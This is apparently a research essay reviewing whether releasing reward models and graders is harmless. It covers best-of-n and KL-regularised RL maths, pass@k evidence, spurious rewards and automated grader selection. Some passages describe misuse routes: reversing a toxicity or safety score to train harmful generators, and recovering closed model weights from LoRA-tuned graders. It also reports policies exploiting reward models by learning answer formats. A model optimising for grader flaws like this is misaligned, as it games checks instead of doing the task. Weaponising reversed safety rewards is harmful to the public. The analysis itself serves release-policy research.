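Developers also have a reason to keep graders general. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) point out in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* that training with a new, randomly initialised score layer can distort what the base model has learned. They kept the language head alongside the score layer and trained the network to produce text and score at the same time. With 400,000 preference pairs, this raised accuracy from 73.4 to 79.8 on one unfamiliar test set and from 71.2 to 73.4 on another.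 Training only a new scoring layer and leaving the base network untouched gave the worst grader, which scored 63.8 on familiar data against 72.1 for ordinary training. These results suggest that the base model's features need some adjustment for grading, but of the graders tested, the one that also kept training to produce text did best on unfamiliar data.

A generative reward model can be used as a general language model without being rebuilt. SkyworkAI accurately lists its 70-billion-parameter pairwise judge under "Text Generation". OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models are better documented. OpenAI fine-tuned them from its open-weight gpt-oss models to read a written content policy and decide whether a text breaks it, and a trainer could use those verdicts as rewards. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) advises against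 using them as chatbots but reports how they behave as chatbots, because anyone who downloads an open model can use it that way. On exam questions in 14 languages, the larger model averaged 80.9% at its highest reasoning effort, against 81.3% for the general model it was fine-tuned from. At the lowest effort, it averaged 78.1% against 74.1%. The sample code on the download page for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* loads it as an ordinary language model and asks it "Who are you?"

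Releasing these graders makes little new available, since gpt-oss was already public. A person who wants a general model can download gpt-oss or Llama directly and gains nothing from extracting it from a grader. A grader adds to the open base only the adjustment that made it good at grading. OpenAI reasoned similarly about risk. It had trained the graders without additional biological or cybersecurity data, so it applied its earlier worst-case estimates for gpt-oss to them as well.

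A grader made from an unreleased model is different because publishing it could release most or all of that model, and developers naturally tend to make graders this way. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper on the method, made its reward model from the same language model it was training as the policy, because a reward model has to understand language. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) describes using the same architecture for both as standard practice, often with the same starting checkpoint. If a company published a generative grader made from its best closed model, it would be releasing a complete, lightly altered copy of that model. A scalar grader might include everything except the output layer. An outsider could then train a new output layer on ordinary text with very little computation compared with pretraining.

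Several such graders together could reveal more about the model they were built from than one would alone. In *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) recovered a model's exact original weights from a few fine-tuned versions of it. Their method works on versions made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds a small correction to each weight matrix, and they demonstrated it on an image generator and a Mistral language model. The same attack may not work on graders made by changing every weight. But a company that publishes a family of LoRA-tuned graders built from one closed model, perhaps one for each subject, risks letting others recover that model's weights.

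### How a scorer improves a generator

A developer can avoid leakage through weights by starting from an open model. The more basic question is what happens when people use a grader as intended. The simplest way to combine a grader with a generator is best-of-n, which involves drawing n answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, with no training.

Suppose a model solves a certain problem on 10% of its attempts, and someone samples 16 attempts. The chance that all 16 fail is $0.9^{16}$, or about 0.185. A perfect verifier finds a correct answer whenever there is one, so the success rate rises from 10% to about 81%. The gain comes entirely from telling correct attempts from incorrect ones, since the generator is unchanged and the verifier cannot solve the problem itself.

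Real verifiers make mistakes. Suppose this one wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. On a single attempt, the chance of a good answer that it accepts is 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095, and the chance of a bad answer that it accepts is 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045. It therefore accepts 14% of attempts, and 0.095/0.14 or 68% of the accepted ones are correct. The chance that it accepts at least one of 16 is $1 - 0.86^{16}$, or 91%. If the user picks at random among the accepted answers, the success rate is

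$$0.91 \times 0.68 \approx 62\%$$

That is still six times the original rate, but it is nearly 20 points lower than it would be with a perfect verifier, even though this one is right 95% of the time. With unlimited attempts, the rate would approach 100% with a perfect verifier but could never pass 68% with this one.

The losses grow with difficulty. If the model succeeds on only 1% of attempts, the same verifier accepts 0.95% of attempts correctly and 4.95% wrongly, so 84% of what it accepts is wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) works out this effect in general and checks it by having human experts re-mark answers that a verifier had passed. The share of false passes rose with the number of attempts that a problem needed. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found a related pattern in coding problems, where false passes became more common with each further attempt.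 Each attempt is independent, but easy problems tend to pass early, so the problems that remain are those on which false passes are likely. When wrong answers were penalized, further attempts soon did more harm than good for some models.

These results count against any claim that a grader built with little effort or care turns a weak model into a strong one. They also show that a good grader is valuable when the model's attempts include a correct answer that nobody can pick out. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems and found many such problems, which the model solved only rarely. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports from the same work that accuracy when a reward model chooses the answer levels off well below the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. Better graders could close that gap without any improvement in the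 generator.

### The optimal policy

Best-of-n pays for its gain every time, with 16 attempts for each answer. Reinforcement learning pays once, by changing the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely on the first attempt. The standard objective rewards a high average score and charges for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the policy before training:

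$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer and $r$ is the grader's score. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average, over answers from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

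The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities again sum to 1. To see why this is the maximum, solve the formula for the score, which gives $r = \beta \ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \ln Z$, and put that into the objective. The reference model cancels and leaves

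$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is a penalty that is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only best policy.

The reference model incurs no divergence penalty, so its value of $J$ is its average score. The best policy's $J$ must be at least as high after its own penalty is subtracted, so its average score exceeds the reference model's by at least $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_{\text{ref}})$. The gain is zero only if the grader gives the same score to every answer that the reference model might produce. Any grader that distinguishes among a generator's answers can therefore raise that generator's average score, but if the grader measures the wrong thing, the policy improves at the wrong thing. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) shows that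 if a trainer optimises a faulty score in place of the true one, the shortfall on the true objective is exactly $\beta$ times the divergence between the two resulting policies.

Suppose answers to the earlier problem score 1 if correct and 0 if incorrect. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor for correct answers is $e^2$, or 7.39, which raises the success rate from 10% to 0.739/(0.739 + 0.9), or 45%. With $\beta = 0.25$ it rises to 86%. At $\beta = 0.272$ the best policy succeeds 81% of the time, the same as best-of-16 with a perfect verifier. When the success rates match and the score has only two values, the two methods give exactly the same distribution of answers.

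This result is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the exponential form to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory of the 2000s, and says that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief about what to say and the score as evidence that updates it. The formula uses only one number for each answer, so it is the same whether that number comes from a script of a few dozen lines or a network of eight billion parameters. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that training on human preferences and training on correctness checks share the objective and differ only in where the score $r$ comes from.

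Scorers and generators are also hard to separate mathematically. An open base model and an open reward model together determine the best policy completely, so publishing the reward model specifies the tuned model, though someone still has to train it. Conversely, Christian and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, any two language models define a reward for which one is the tuned version of the other. This reward is the scaled logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Publishing a base model and a tuned version of it therefore also publishes a grader of sorts. Christian and colleagues found the raw ratio unreliable because it gives extreme values to tokens that neither model would ever use, and they had to weight it to get sensible scores.

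Using the formula does not always require training. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) used a reward model made from the small version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to score candidate next tokens and shift another model's probabilities as it wrote. *Portable Reward Tuning* (2025) starts from the same objective and aims to make fine-tuning reusable across different pretrained models. This might be possible because the reference model and the reward are separate factors in the formula, so one can change while the other stays the same.

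### How far the policy moves, and what it cannot reach

Divergence from the original model measures how much a grader disturbs it. For best-of-n, researchers long calculated this divergence as $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 1.84 nats at $n = 16$ (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the expression is an upper bound, not the exact value as many papers had claimed. Their counterexample is a model that gives one of two answers with equal probability. As $n$ increases, the expression grows without limit, but the actual divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

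The bound is also loose in the 10% example. Best-of-16 with a perfect verifier raises the share of correct answers from 10% to 81%, a divergence of about 1.42 nats. With 1,000 attempts the bound is 5.91 nats, but the actual divergence can't exceed ln 10, or about 2.30. The bound is close only when every answer is so improbable that the model would rarely produce the same one twice, as with long free-form text.

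*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves that best-of-n also raises the average score above the reference model's. Beirami and colleagues add that a small divergence is desirable because the reference model then keeps most of its capabilities. This matters for the dispute over release because applying a mathematics grader to a general language model produces a general language model that is better at mathematics, not a mathematics tool. More careful training preserves more of the model's generality.

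The reference model also sets a firm limit. The formula multiplies its probabilities, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero whatever its score, and drawing more attempts will not find it either. Language models assign at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so in practice the obstacle is that some answers are very rare. An answer with a probability of one in a million appears in about one of every 62,500 sets of 16 attempts. In the formula, a small enough $\beta$ would still make that answer common. In training, however, the policy learns only from answers it has drawn, so the grader cannot reward an answer that never comes up. A strong grader is therefore much less useful with a weak generator than with a strong one. Experiments are needed to show how far actual training stays within this limit, because training a network on one problem also changes its answers to others.

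### The reversed toxicity score

Of the four graders, only the toxicity predictor is narrow in output, weights and subject, and it is also the one that people have used for an openly dangerous purpose. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the drug-discovery company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals was preparing a talk for an arms-control conference when it changed its drug-discovery software to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within hours, the software had generated 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including an extremely lethal nerve agent. The researchers said that in decades of using computers to improve health, they had never thought about misuse.

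Nobody made any of the molecules. A later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, stresses that the exercise proved how easily someone can redirect such a system, not that the particular structures are toxic. Graders can be redirected in the same way. Reversing the score changes $r$ to $-r$ in the formula, and the policy then favors whatever it used to avoid, so a reward model for safe answers can be used to train a policy to give unsafe ones. The developer of a grader decides what it measures, but whoever runs the training decides whether to reward or penalize what it measures.

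So if narrow use means harmless use, a grader's narrow output does not guarantee it, even when the grader is also narrow in weights and subject. But the case supports the leak argument less than it may seem to. The predictor was dangerous only together with a generator that could already propose molecules, and the combined system could still only design molecules, not browse the web or write software. Its narrow subject limited the range of what it could do without limiting the harm.

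An advocate of release could therefore drop the original premise and argue that a grader narrow in subject does not help to train general agents. This is a far better premise, and it applies to the toxicity predictor. It applies less clearly to the answer-checking script, which would naturally be used to train a general language model. In that case, the premise holds only if training on checkable problems improves the model only on checkable problems. The premise does not apply to the large open reward models, which are narrow only in output. Liu and colleagues designed the Skywork-Reward-V2 series for "versatility across a wide range of tasks", and tested it on general preferences, objective correctness and safety, among other things.

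## Whether reward creates ability or brings out what pretraining supplied

One premise of the harmlessness argument is that a model's ability comes from pretraining and a grader's scores only bring it out. The LessWrong post gives a similar reason for calling reward models safe. Testing this premise requires distinguishing two changes that look the same in an ordinary accuracy score. The model may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may now reliably solve problems it used to solve once in twenty tries.

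### Pass@1 and pass@k

Researchers separate these two changes by giving the model more attempts. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt at a problem succeeds, averaged over a set of problems. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, which is also what best-of-n would achieve with a perfect verifier. If the model solves a problem on a fraction $p$ of independent attempts, then for that problem

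$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has ten problems, and a base model solves each of eight on 10% of its attempts and never solves the other two. Its pass@1 is 8%, its pass@16 is 65% and its pass@256 is 80%. Training then raises the success rate on each of the eight problems to 60%. Pass@1 rises to 48%, but pass@256 is still 80%, because the model solves the same eight problems as before.

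Training can also lower pass@256. Suppose it raises the success rate on seven of the eight problems to 70% but makes the model stop using the only approach that worked on the eighth. Pass@1 is now 49%, slightly better than before, but pass@256 has fallen to 70%. On a graph of pass@k against $k$, the trained model's curve starts above the base model's and ends below it.

### Base models with many attempts

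Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossing in many comparisons. For mathematics, they compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B) with versions that another team had trained using GRPO and a reward for correct answers only. The trained models scored higher when each model had one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. Code and visual reasoning gave similar results.

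In the paper's own training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. The paper also tests six reinforcement-learning algorithms, each of which left a gap of more than 40 points between the trained model's pass@1 and the base model's pass@256. The trained models therefore solved far fewer problems in a single attempt than the base model solved at least once in 256 attempts.

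A model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right number by bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024 the counts were five of six and four of six. These samples are small, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which requires correct reasoning as well as a correct final answer. It concludes that reinforcement learning does promote correct reasoning. However, luck is unlikely to explain the results on code, where a program has to pass every test.

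This study supports the view that reward brings out existing ability, at least for single answers in mathematics and code and for the amounts of training in the open models it examined. It also found that training on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 did extend what Qwen2.5-Math-7B could solve. The trained version stayed well above its base model throughout the comparison. Publishing a strong model's worked solutions may therefore do more than publishing a grader to help others train abilities that an open base model lacks.

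### Longer training and rare successes

ProRL, a 2025 paper, reports that prolonged reinforcement learning enables a model to solve problems its base model cannot. The run was long for its time. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes its own 7,400-step run as 3.5 times larger, which suggests ProRL ran for roughly 2,100 steps. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training could eventually beat the base model, so their result and ProRL's may be compatible.

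Training length can't be the whole explanation, because a short run can have the same effect. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems for only 200 steps and tested them with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Most often, especially in mathematics, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task that the Qwen base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change on one programming benchmark. Whether coverage grows or shrinks seems to depend on the base model, the training problems and the test.

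The BoxNet gain doesn't prove that training created an ability. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 only by making it use an existing method more often. Its pass@1024 on that problem would rise from about 10% to 87%. Cheng and colleagues prove more generally, in a simplified model of reasoning, that pass@k at large $k$ depends mainly on problems with a success rate near $1/k$, and that shifting probability among existing strategies can raise or lower pass@k.

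They also sorted each model's 16 answers to each of 240 questions by strategy. The trained Qwen model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for its base model. Yet 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy that none of the base model's 16 answers had used. In one programming question, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, which is faster. Sixteen samples are too few to tell whether such strategies were absent from the base model or just rare.

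No number of samples could fully settle whether reward creates ability, because with unlimited attempts a base model would solve nearly everything. Yue and colleagues accept this for an "astronomically large" $k$. Pass@k measures whether successes are common enough to find within a given number of samples. In these experiments, "creating" an ability therefore means making successes common enough to find, which is a matter of degree.

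### Agents acting over many steps

Most of this evidence concerns single answers, while the release dispute is about agents. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a small search agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 200 questions. The agent could search for up to five rounds, and a script graded its final answer by comparing it with a stored one. They then gave the base and trained agents 64 attempts at each test question.

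Some questions required searches in sequence, such as finding out who directed a film before looking up the director's nationality. The base agent solved 77 of 100 such questions. The trained agent solved 81, including five that the base agent had missed, but it missed one that the base agent had solved. It also gained five and lost one on another 100 questions, where the two searches were independent. Imitating expert searches on the same 200 training questions lowered the number of sequential questions solved from 77 to 73.

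Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning "meaningfully teaches new capabilities" to agents, but the counts are too small to support so strong a claim. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen about 22% of the time. Pooling both kinds of search question gives ten gained and two lost, which lowers this to about 4%. On mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the agent gained three and lost three, so some changes of this size are noise. Their analysis also found that training shifted the agent toward strategies the base model already used and mostly improved how it combined the facts it had found. The study is some evidence that training lets an agent solve more questions within 64 attempts, but the mechanism it describes is bringing out ability the base model already had.

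Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) reported larger effects in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on four tasks, and the trained models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. The lead depended on how many turns the agent had. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the 8-billion-parameter model solved in at least one of eight attempts, before and after training with GRPO.

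| Task | Base, a quarter of the turns | Trained, a quarter of the turns | Base, all turns | Trained, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a frozen lake in a grid world | 34.0 | 31.9 | 58.5 | 78.0 |
| Writing code over several turns | 42.8 | 31.5 | 56.8 | 66.5 |
| Calling software functions | 4.8 | 3.8 | 37.8 | 45.0 |
| Querying a database | 29.8 | 27.0 | 40.8 | 49.4 |

To find out why, the researchers put the trained and untrained 4-billion-parameter models in identical situations and compared their next actions. The trained model did better in only 46.8% of the coding situations and 42.8% of the lake situations. After a mistake inserted by the researchers, it did better in 67.3% of the coding situations and 65.7% of the lake situations. Training had improved recovery from errors much more than individual moves, which explains why the agents needed many turns to benefit.

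The base model gave fairly ordinary probabilities to the trained model's individual actions, but it gave complete successful runs much lower probabilities than the trained model did. This is partly inevitable, since the runs came from the trained model, but small differences at each step also compound over long tasks. An agent that gets each of 200 steps right 90% of the time, and can't recover from an error, finishes about once in 1.4 billion attempts. At 99% per step, it finishes about once in seven or eight. The first agent can do every step but would almost never finish the task, so for agents, bringing out ability can have the same practical effect as creating it.

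### Random and wrong rewards

If reward only brings out abilities a model already has, it may not need to be a good reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba specialised for mathematics, with several kinds of reward. Its accuracy on the benchmark MATH-500 rose by 29.1 points with correct grading, 24.1 with incorrect labels, 21.4 with random rewards and 13.8 with a reward for the answer's format.

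Shao, Li and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, the part of GRPO that removes the incentive for large changes. Random rewards don't favor good answers over bad ones, so their effects might otherwise be expected to cancel out. Suppose the limits on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one are 0.8 and 1.2. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach the upper limit, because its probability can rise by a ratio of at most 1.11, but the lower limit removes the incentive to push it below 0.72. A token with a probability of 0.01 can reach both limits. Over many random updates, the model does more of what it already tended to do. This model tended to reason by writing code without running it, and the share of answers that did so rose from 65% to over 90%. A follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that a different prompt improved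 the same model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training.

The same random rewards often failed on Llama 3 and on OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, the gains also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pretraining data may have included MATH-500. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesises that random rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. On a benchmark absent from the pretraining data, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

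Memorisation may not be the full explanation. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that meaningless rewards can also help outside contaminated settings. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an experiment in which an OLMo 2 checkpoint was trained on strings of random tokens instead of questions, with rewards decided by coin toss. When the prompt still told the model to solve a mathematics problem and show its reasoning, its accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The researchers saw the same pattern in two other model families, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. According to the review, the cause is unsettled, though the competing explanations all depend on what the base model could already do.

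These results are the best evidence for the claim that the choice of grader hardly matters, but they come from mathematics. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same kind of test on open-ended requests to a chat assistant. It used 10,000 prompts and GRPO, and averaged the results over five benchmarks.

| Policy | Before training | Random rewards | Skywork's open 8-billion-parameter reward model |
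|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 9.6 | 11.0 | 28.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 11.6 | 12.6 | 37.3 |

Random rewards produced 74% of the gain from correct grading on MATH-500, but only 7% and 4% of the gain from the reward model here, so the information in the scores clearly matters for open-ended work. The reward model helped much less when training started from a finished chat model. It raised the instruction-tuned versions of the same two models from 29.3 to 33.7 and from 41.0 to 44.5. Much of its benefit to the base models therefore probably came from turning them into chat assistants, which anyone can already download.

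### Returns to reinforcement-learning compute

The benefit of a grader also depends on how much computation the trainer spends with it. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure this, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, and developed a training recipe called ScaleRL. They fitted the pass rate $R$ on held-out problems after an amount of compute $C$ to a curve that levels off:

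$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, $B$ is 1 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is 4,000 GPU-hours. It reaches 40% after 4,000 hours, 52% after 16,000 and about 58% after 64,000. The last 48,000 hours add less than 6 points. Khatri and colleagues fitted curves to the earlier part of a run, and the curves predicted the rest well, up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

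The ceiling depended on details of the training method. Calculating the model's last layer with greater numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%, with the same kind of model and grader. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues varied the turn limit while training agents and gained an average of 7.5 points at a quarter of the turns, without changing how they calculated the reward. A team that downloads a grader therefore won't necessarily get the results that a more skilled team gets from it.

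The base model matters too. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that a much larger model in the ScaleRL experiments matched the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. This supports the view that pretraining supplies much of the ability. But ScaleRL doesn't show whether reward creates ability, because its curves track the success rate of ordinary attempts, and a 61% ceiling could lie well within what the base model solves at large $k$. The forecasts are also less reliable outside the domain the model was trained on. When Cheng and colleagues extended their runs from 200 steps to 350, results in mathematics followed the fitted curves, but those in coding and planning were more erratic.

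### Why latent ability still needs a grader

Graders could still do harm even if Yue and colleagues are right that reward only brings out ability that pretraining supplied. A base model that succeeds once in 256 attempts is of little use without a grader, either to pick out the successful attempt (best-of-n) or to train the model. The more latent ability open base models have, the more a good grader can bring out. Agents need the training more than chat models do, because many of their actions, such as making a payment, can't be tried repeatedly until one attempt is right.

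Bringing out this ability can also take far less compute than pretraining. Khatri and colleagues put DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning run from a base model, which produced a large gain on AIME 2024, at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute for pretraining. Someone who starts from an open base model doesn't have to repeat the pretraining, which is about 96% of the combined compute.

The random-reward results are a better argument for release, since withholding a good grader achieves little if a bad one works nearly as well. That may be true of certain models on older mathematics benchmarks, but the good grader there is a short script that nobody could usefully withhold. In open-ended writing, where a good grader takes real work to build, random rewards were almost useless.

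For agents, the evidence depends on the kind of grader. In the grid world, Zhu and colleagues could calculate the exact value of every action, and rewarding the agent with those values made it much better when turns were short. Function calls have no such values, and two methods that estimate the value of intermediate steps did no better than GRPO under tight limits. An accurate process reward model for realistic agent work would thus be valuable and hard to replace. But both agent studies got their main gains from checks on the final result, and neither needed a published reward model, so a rule that kept every learned grader closed would not have prevented them.

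## Whether many narrow graders add up to training for a general agent

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei claims that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He calls this the verifier's law and expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The leak argument relies on something close to this, because one of its premises is that open graders together supply a training signal across many kinds of task. If Wei is right, whether they do depends on how many kinds of task people can verify and how many of the resulting graders they publish.

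Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. A trainer can check many solutions at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank several solutions to one problem, not just pass or fail them.

His examples include BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Answering one may require searching hundreds of websites, but checking a proposed answer is quick, and a script that has the correct answer stored can do it almost instantly. These questions have the first four properties but not the fifth, because each answer is either right or wrong, though Wei notes that averaging over many examples gives a continuous score.

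A plan for a year of research has almost none of the five properties. Experts disagree about which plans are good, and the outcome isn't known for a year. Grading a group of 16 plans by their outcomes would take 16 research teams, and a good plan can still fail through bad luck. Wei gives the similar example of a new diet, which someone can propose in a sentence but which takes years to test. An AI judge could mark the plan against a rubric, which would be fast and easy to repeat, but the score would measure how good the plan looks on paper.

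Wei also treats the ability to verify solutions as equivalent to the ability to create an RL environment, but a trainer also needs tasks of suitable difficulty and software to run them in, which take a good deal of work to make. His historical evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved them so far. This evidence is weaker than it looks because there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks to compare with, since, as Wei says himself, benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular.

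### An agent that collects graders

Even if every kind of task had an open grader, a trainer would still have to find the right one for each question. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this automatically. It starts with a library containing one open Skywork reward model. For each training question, a language model uses the question, the policy's answer and a reference answer to decide whether any grader in the library is suitable. If none is, the system makes a new one.

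For work that needs judgement, such as chat, the system searches Hugging Face for a reward model with at most 10 billion parameters, downloads it and writes the code to run it. For work with checkable results, it considers up to five plans for a checking script and implements the best one in Python. The script might extract a final number or run a program against test cases. Before adding a grader to the library, the system test-runs it if it is a script, or compares its own description of the grader with the model's documentation if it is a reward model.

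Feng and colleagues trained two policies with GRPO on about 11,000 questions in mathematics, programming, translation and chat, then repeated the training with other graders. The averages in the table cover all four subjects and include some tests for which the policies had no training questions.

| Grader used in training | Llama-3.1-8B, average | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Qwen3-8B, average | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K |
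|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.8 | 60.5 | 29.1 | 32.0 |
| Skywork reward model made from Llama | 23.5 | 11.3 | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| Skywork reward model made from Qwen | 31.7 | 16.2 | 33.5 | 0.0 |
| Seed-X, a reward model for translation | 17.3 | 1.2 | 35.1 | 0.0 |
| Skywork's pairwise judge | 34.1 | 44.6 | 39.1 | 51.7 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 39.9 | 72.0 | 45.9 | 92.0 |
| One grader per subject, chosen by hand | 33.6 | 42.4 | 44.4 | 95.3 |
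| RLAR | 41.7 | 73.6 | 47.2 | 93.7 |

No single open reward model was a safe choice for the whole mixture. Training with only the first Skywork model in the table cut Llama's average by 14 points, although the model comes from a series its developers designed for versatility.

The zeros for Qwen exaggerate the damage, however. The final answer was supposed to follow a row of hash marks on GSM8K, but to appear in a box on a second mathematics set. The policies learned to put every answer in a box, and the reward models didn't penalise them for it. On the second set, the same three policies improved from 19.8% to between 35.8% and 72.6%, so they could still do mathematics. Much of RLAR's gain on GSM8K, from 32.0% to 93.7%, probably also came from learning how to present answers, because the gain is so large for school arithmetic.

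Surprisingly, Llama's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.5% to 42.4% after training with the hand-chosen graders, even though the GSM8K grader simply compared the final number with the correct one. Feng and colleagues suggest that RLAR's scripts did better because they included extra test cases and stricter format checks. Training on several subjects at once may also have caused interference, or the results may vary a lot from run to run. In either case, RLAR's lead of one or two points over GPT-5 as a judge means little. The difference in resource use is clearer. Training with GPT-5 as the judge used about 120 million tokens and 288 GPU-hours, while RLAR used 23.7 million tokens and 72 GPU-hours.

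RLAR didn't remove the need for a strong closed model. GPT-5 ran the system, wrote reference answers where the datasets had none, and marked the chat answers and part of the translation work in the final tests. Feng and colleagues separately tested choosing among 50 reward models on 400 items from a reward-model benchmark. The best single reward model passed 87.2% of the items. When GPT-5.1 chose a reward model for each item, the pass rate was 90.4%. When the open-weight model GLM-4.6 chose, it was 88.7%, about six items more than the best single model. Averaging the scores of all 50 passed only 51.5%. A large collection of graders can be worse than one good grader unless something chooses well among them.

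These results support the leak argument for ordinary text tasks, where a program can combine open graders into a training signal that works better than any single grader. None of the tasks required the policy to use tools over many steps, so RLAR provides no evidence about agents.

### The graders behind open agents

The best-documented open agents write software. *R2E-Gym* (2025) introduced a large set of software tasks with test suites, and its best system solved 51% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. *DeepSWE* (2025), from Together AI and Agentica, then used about 4,500 of those tasks to train Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B. The team used reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples and an all-or-nothing reward from each project's tests. After 200 steps, the model's success rate with one attempt per problem had risen from 23% to 42%. The run took six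 days on 64 GPUs.

Together AI also trained a verifier to recognise correct repairs, but used it only after training, to choose among finished attempts. With 16 attempts per problem, the verifier and generated tests together raised the success rate to 59%. A perfect grader would have raised it to 71%, so they achieved a little over half of the possible improvement.

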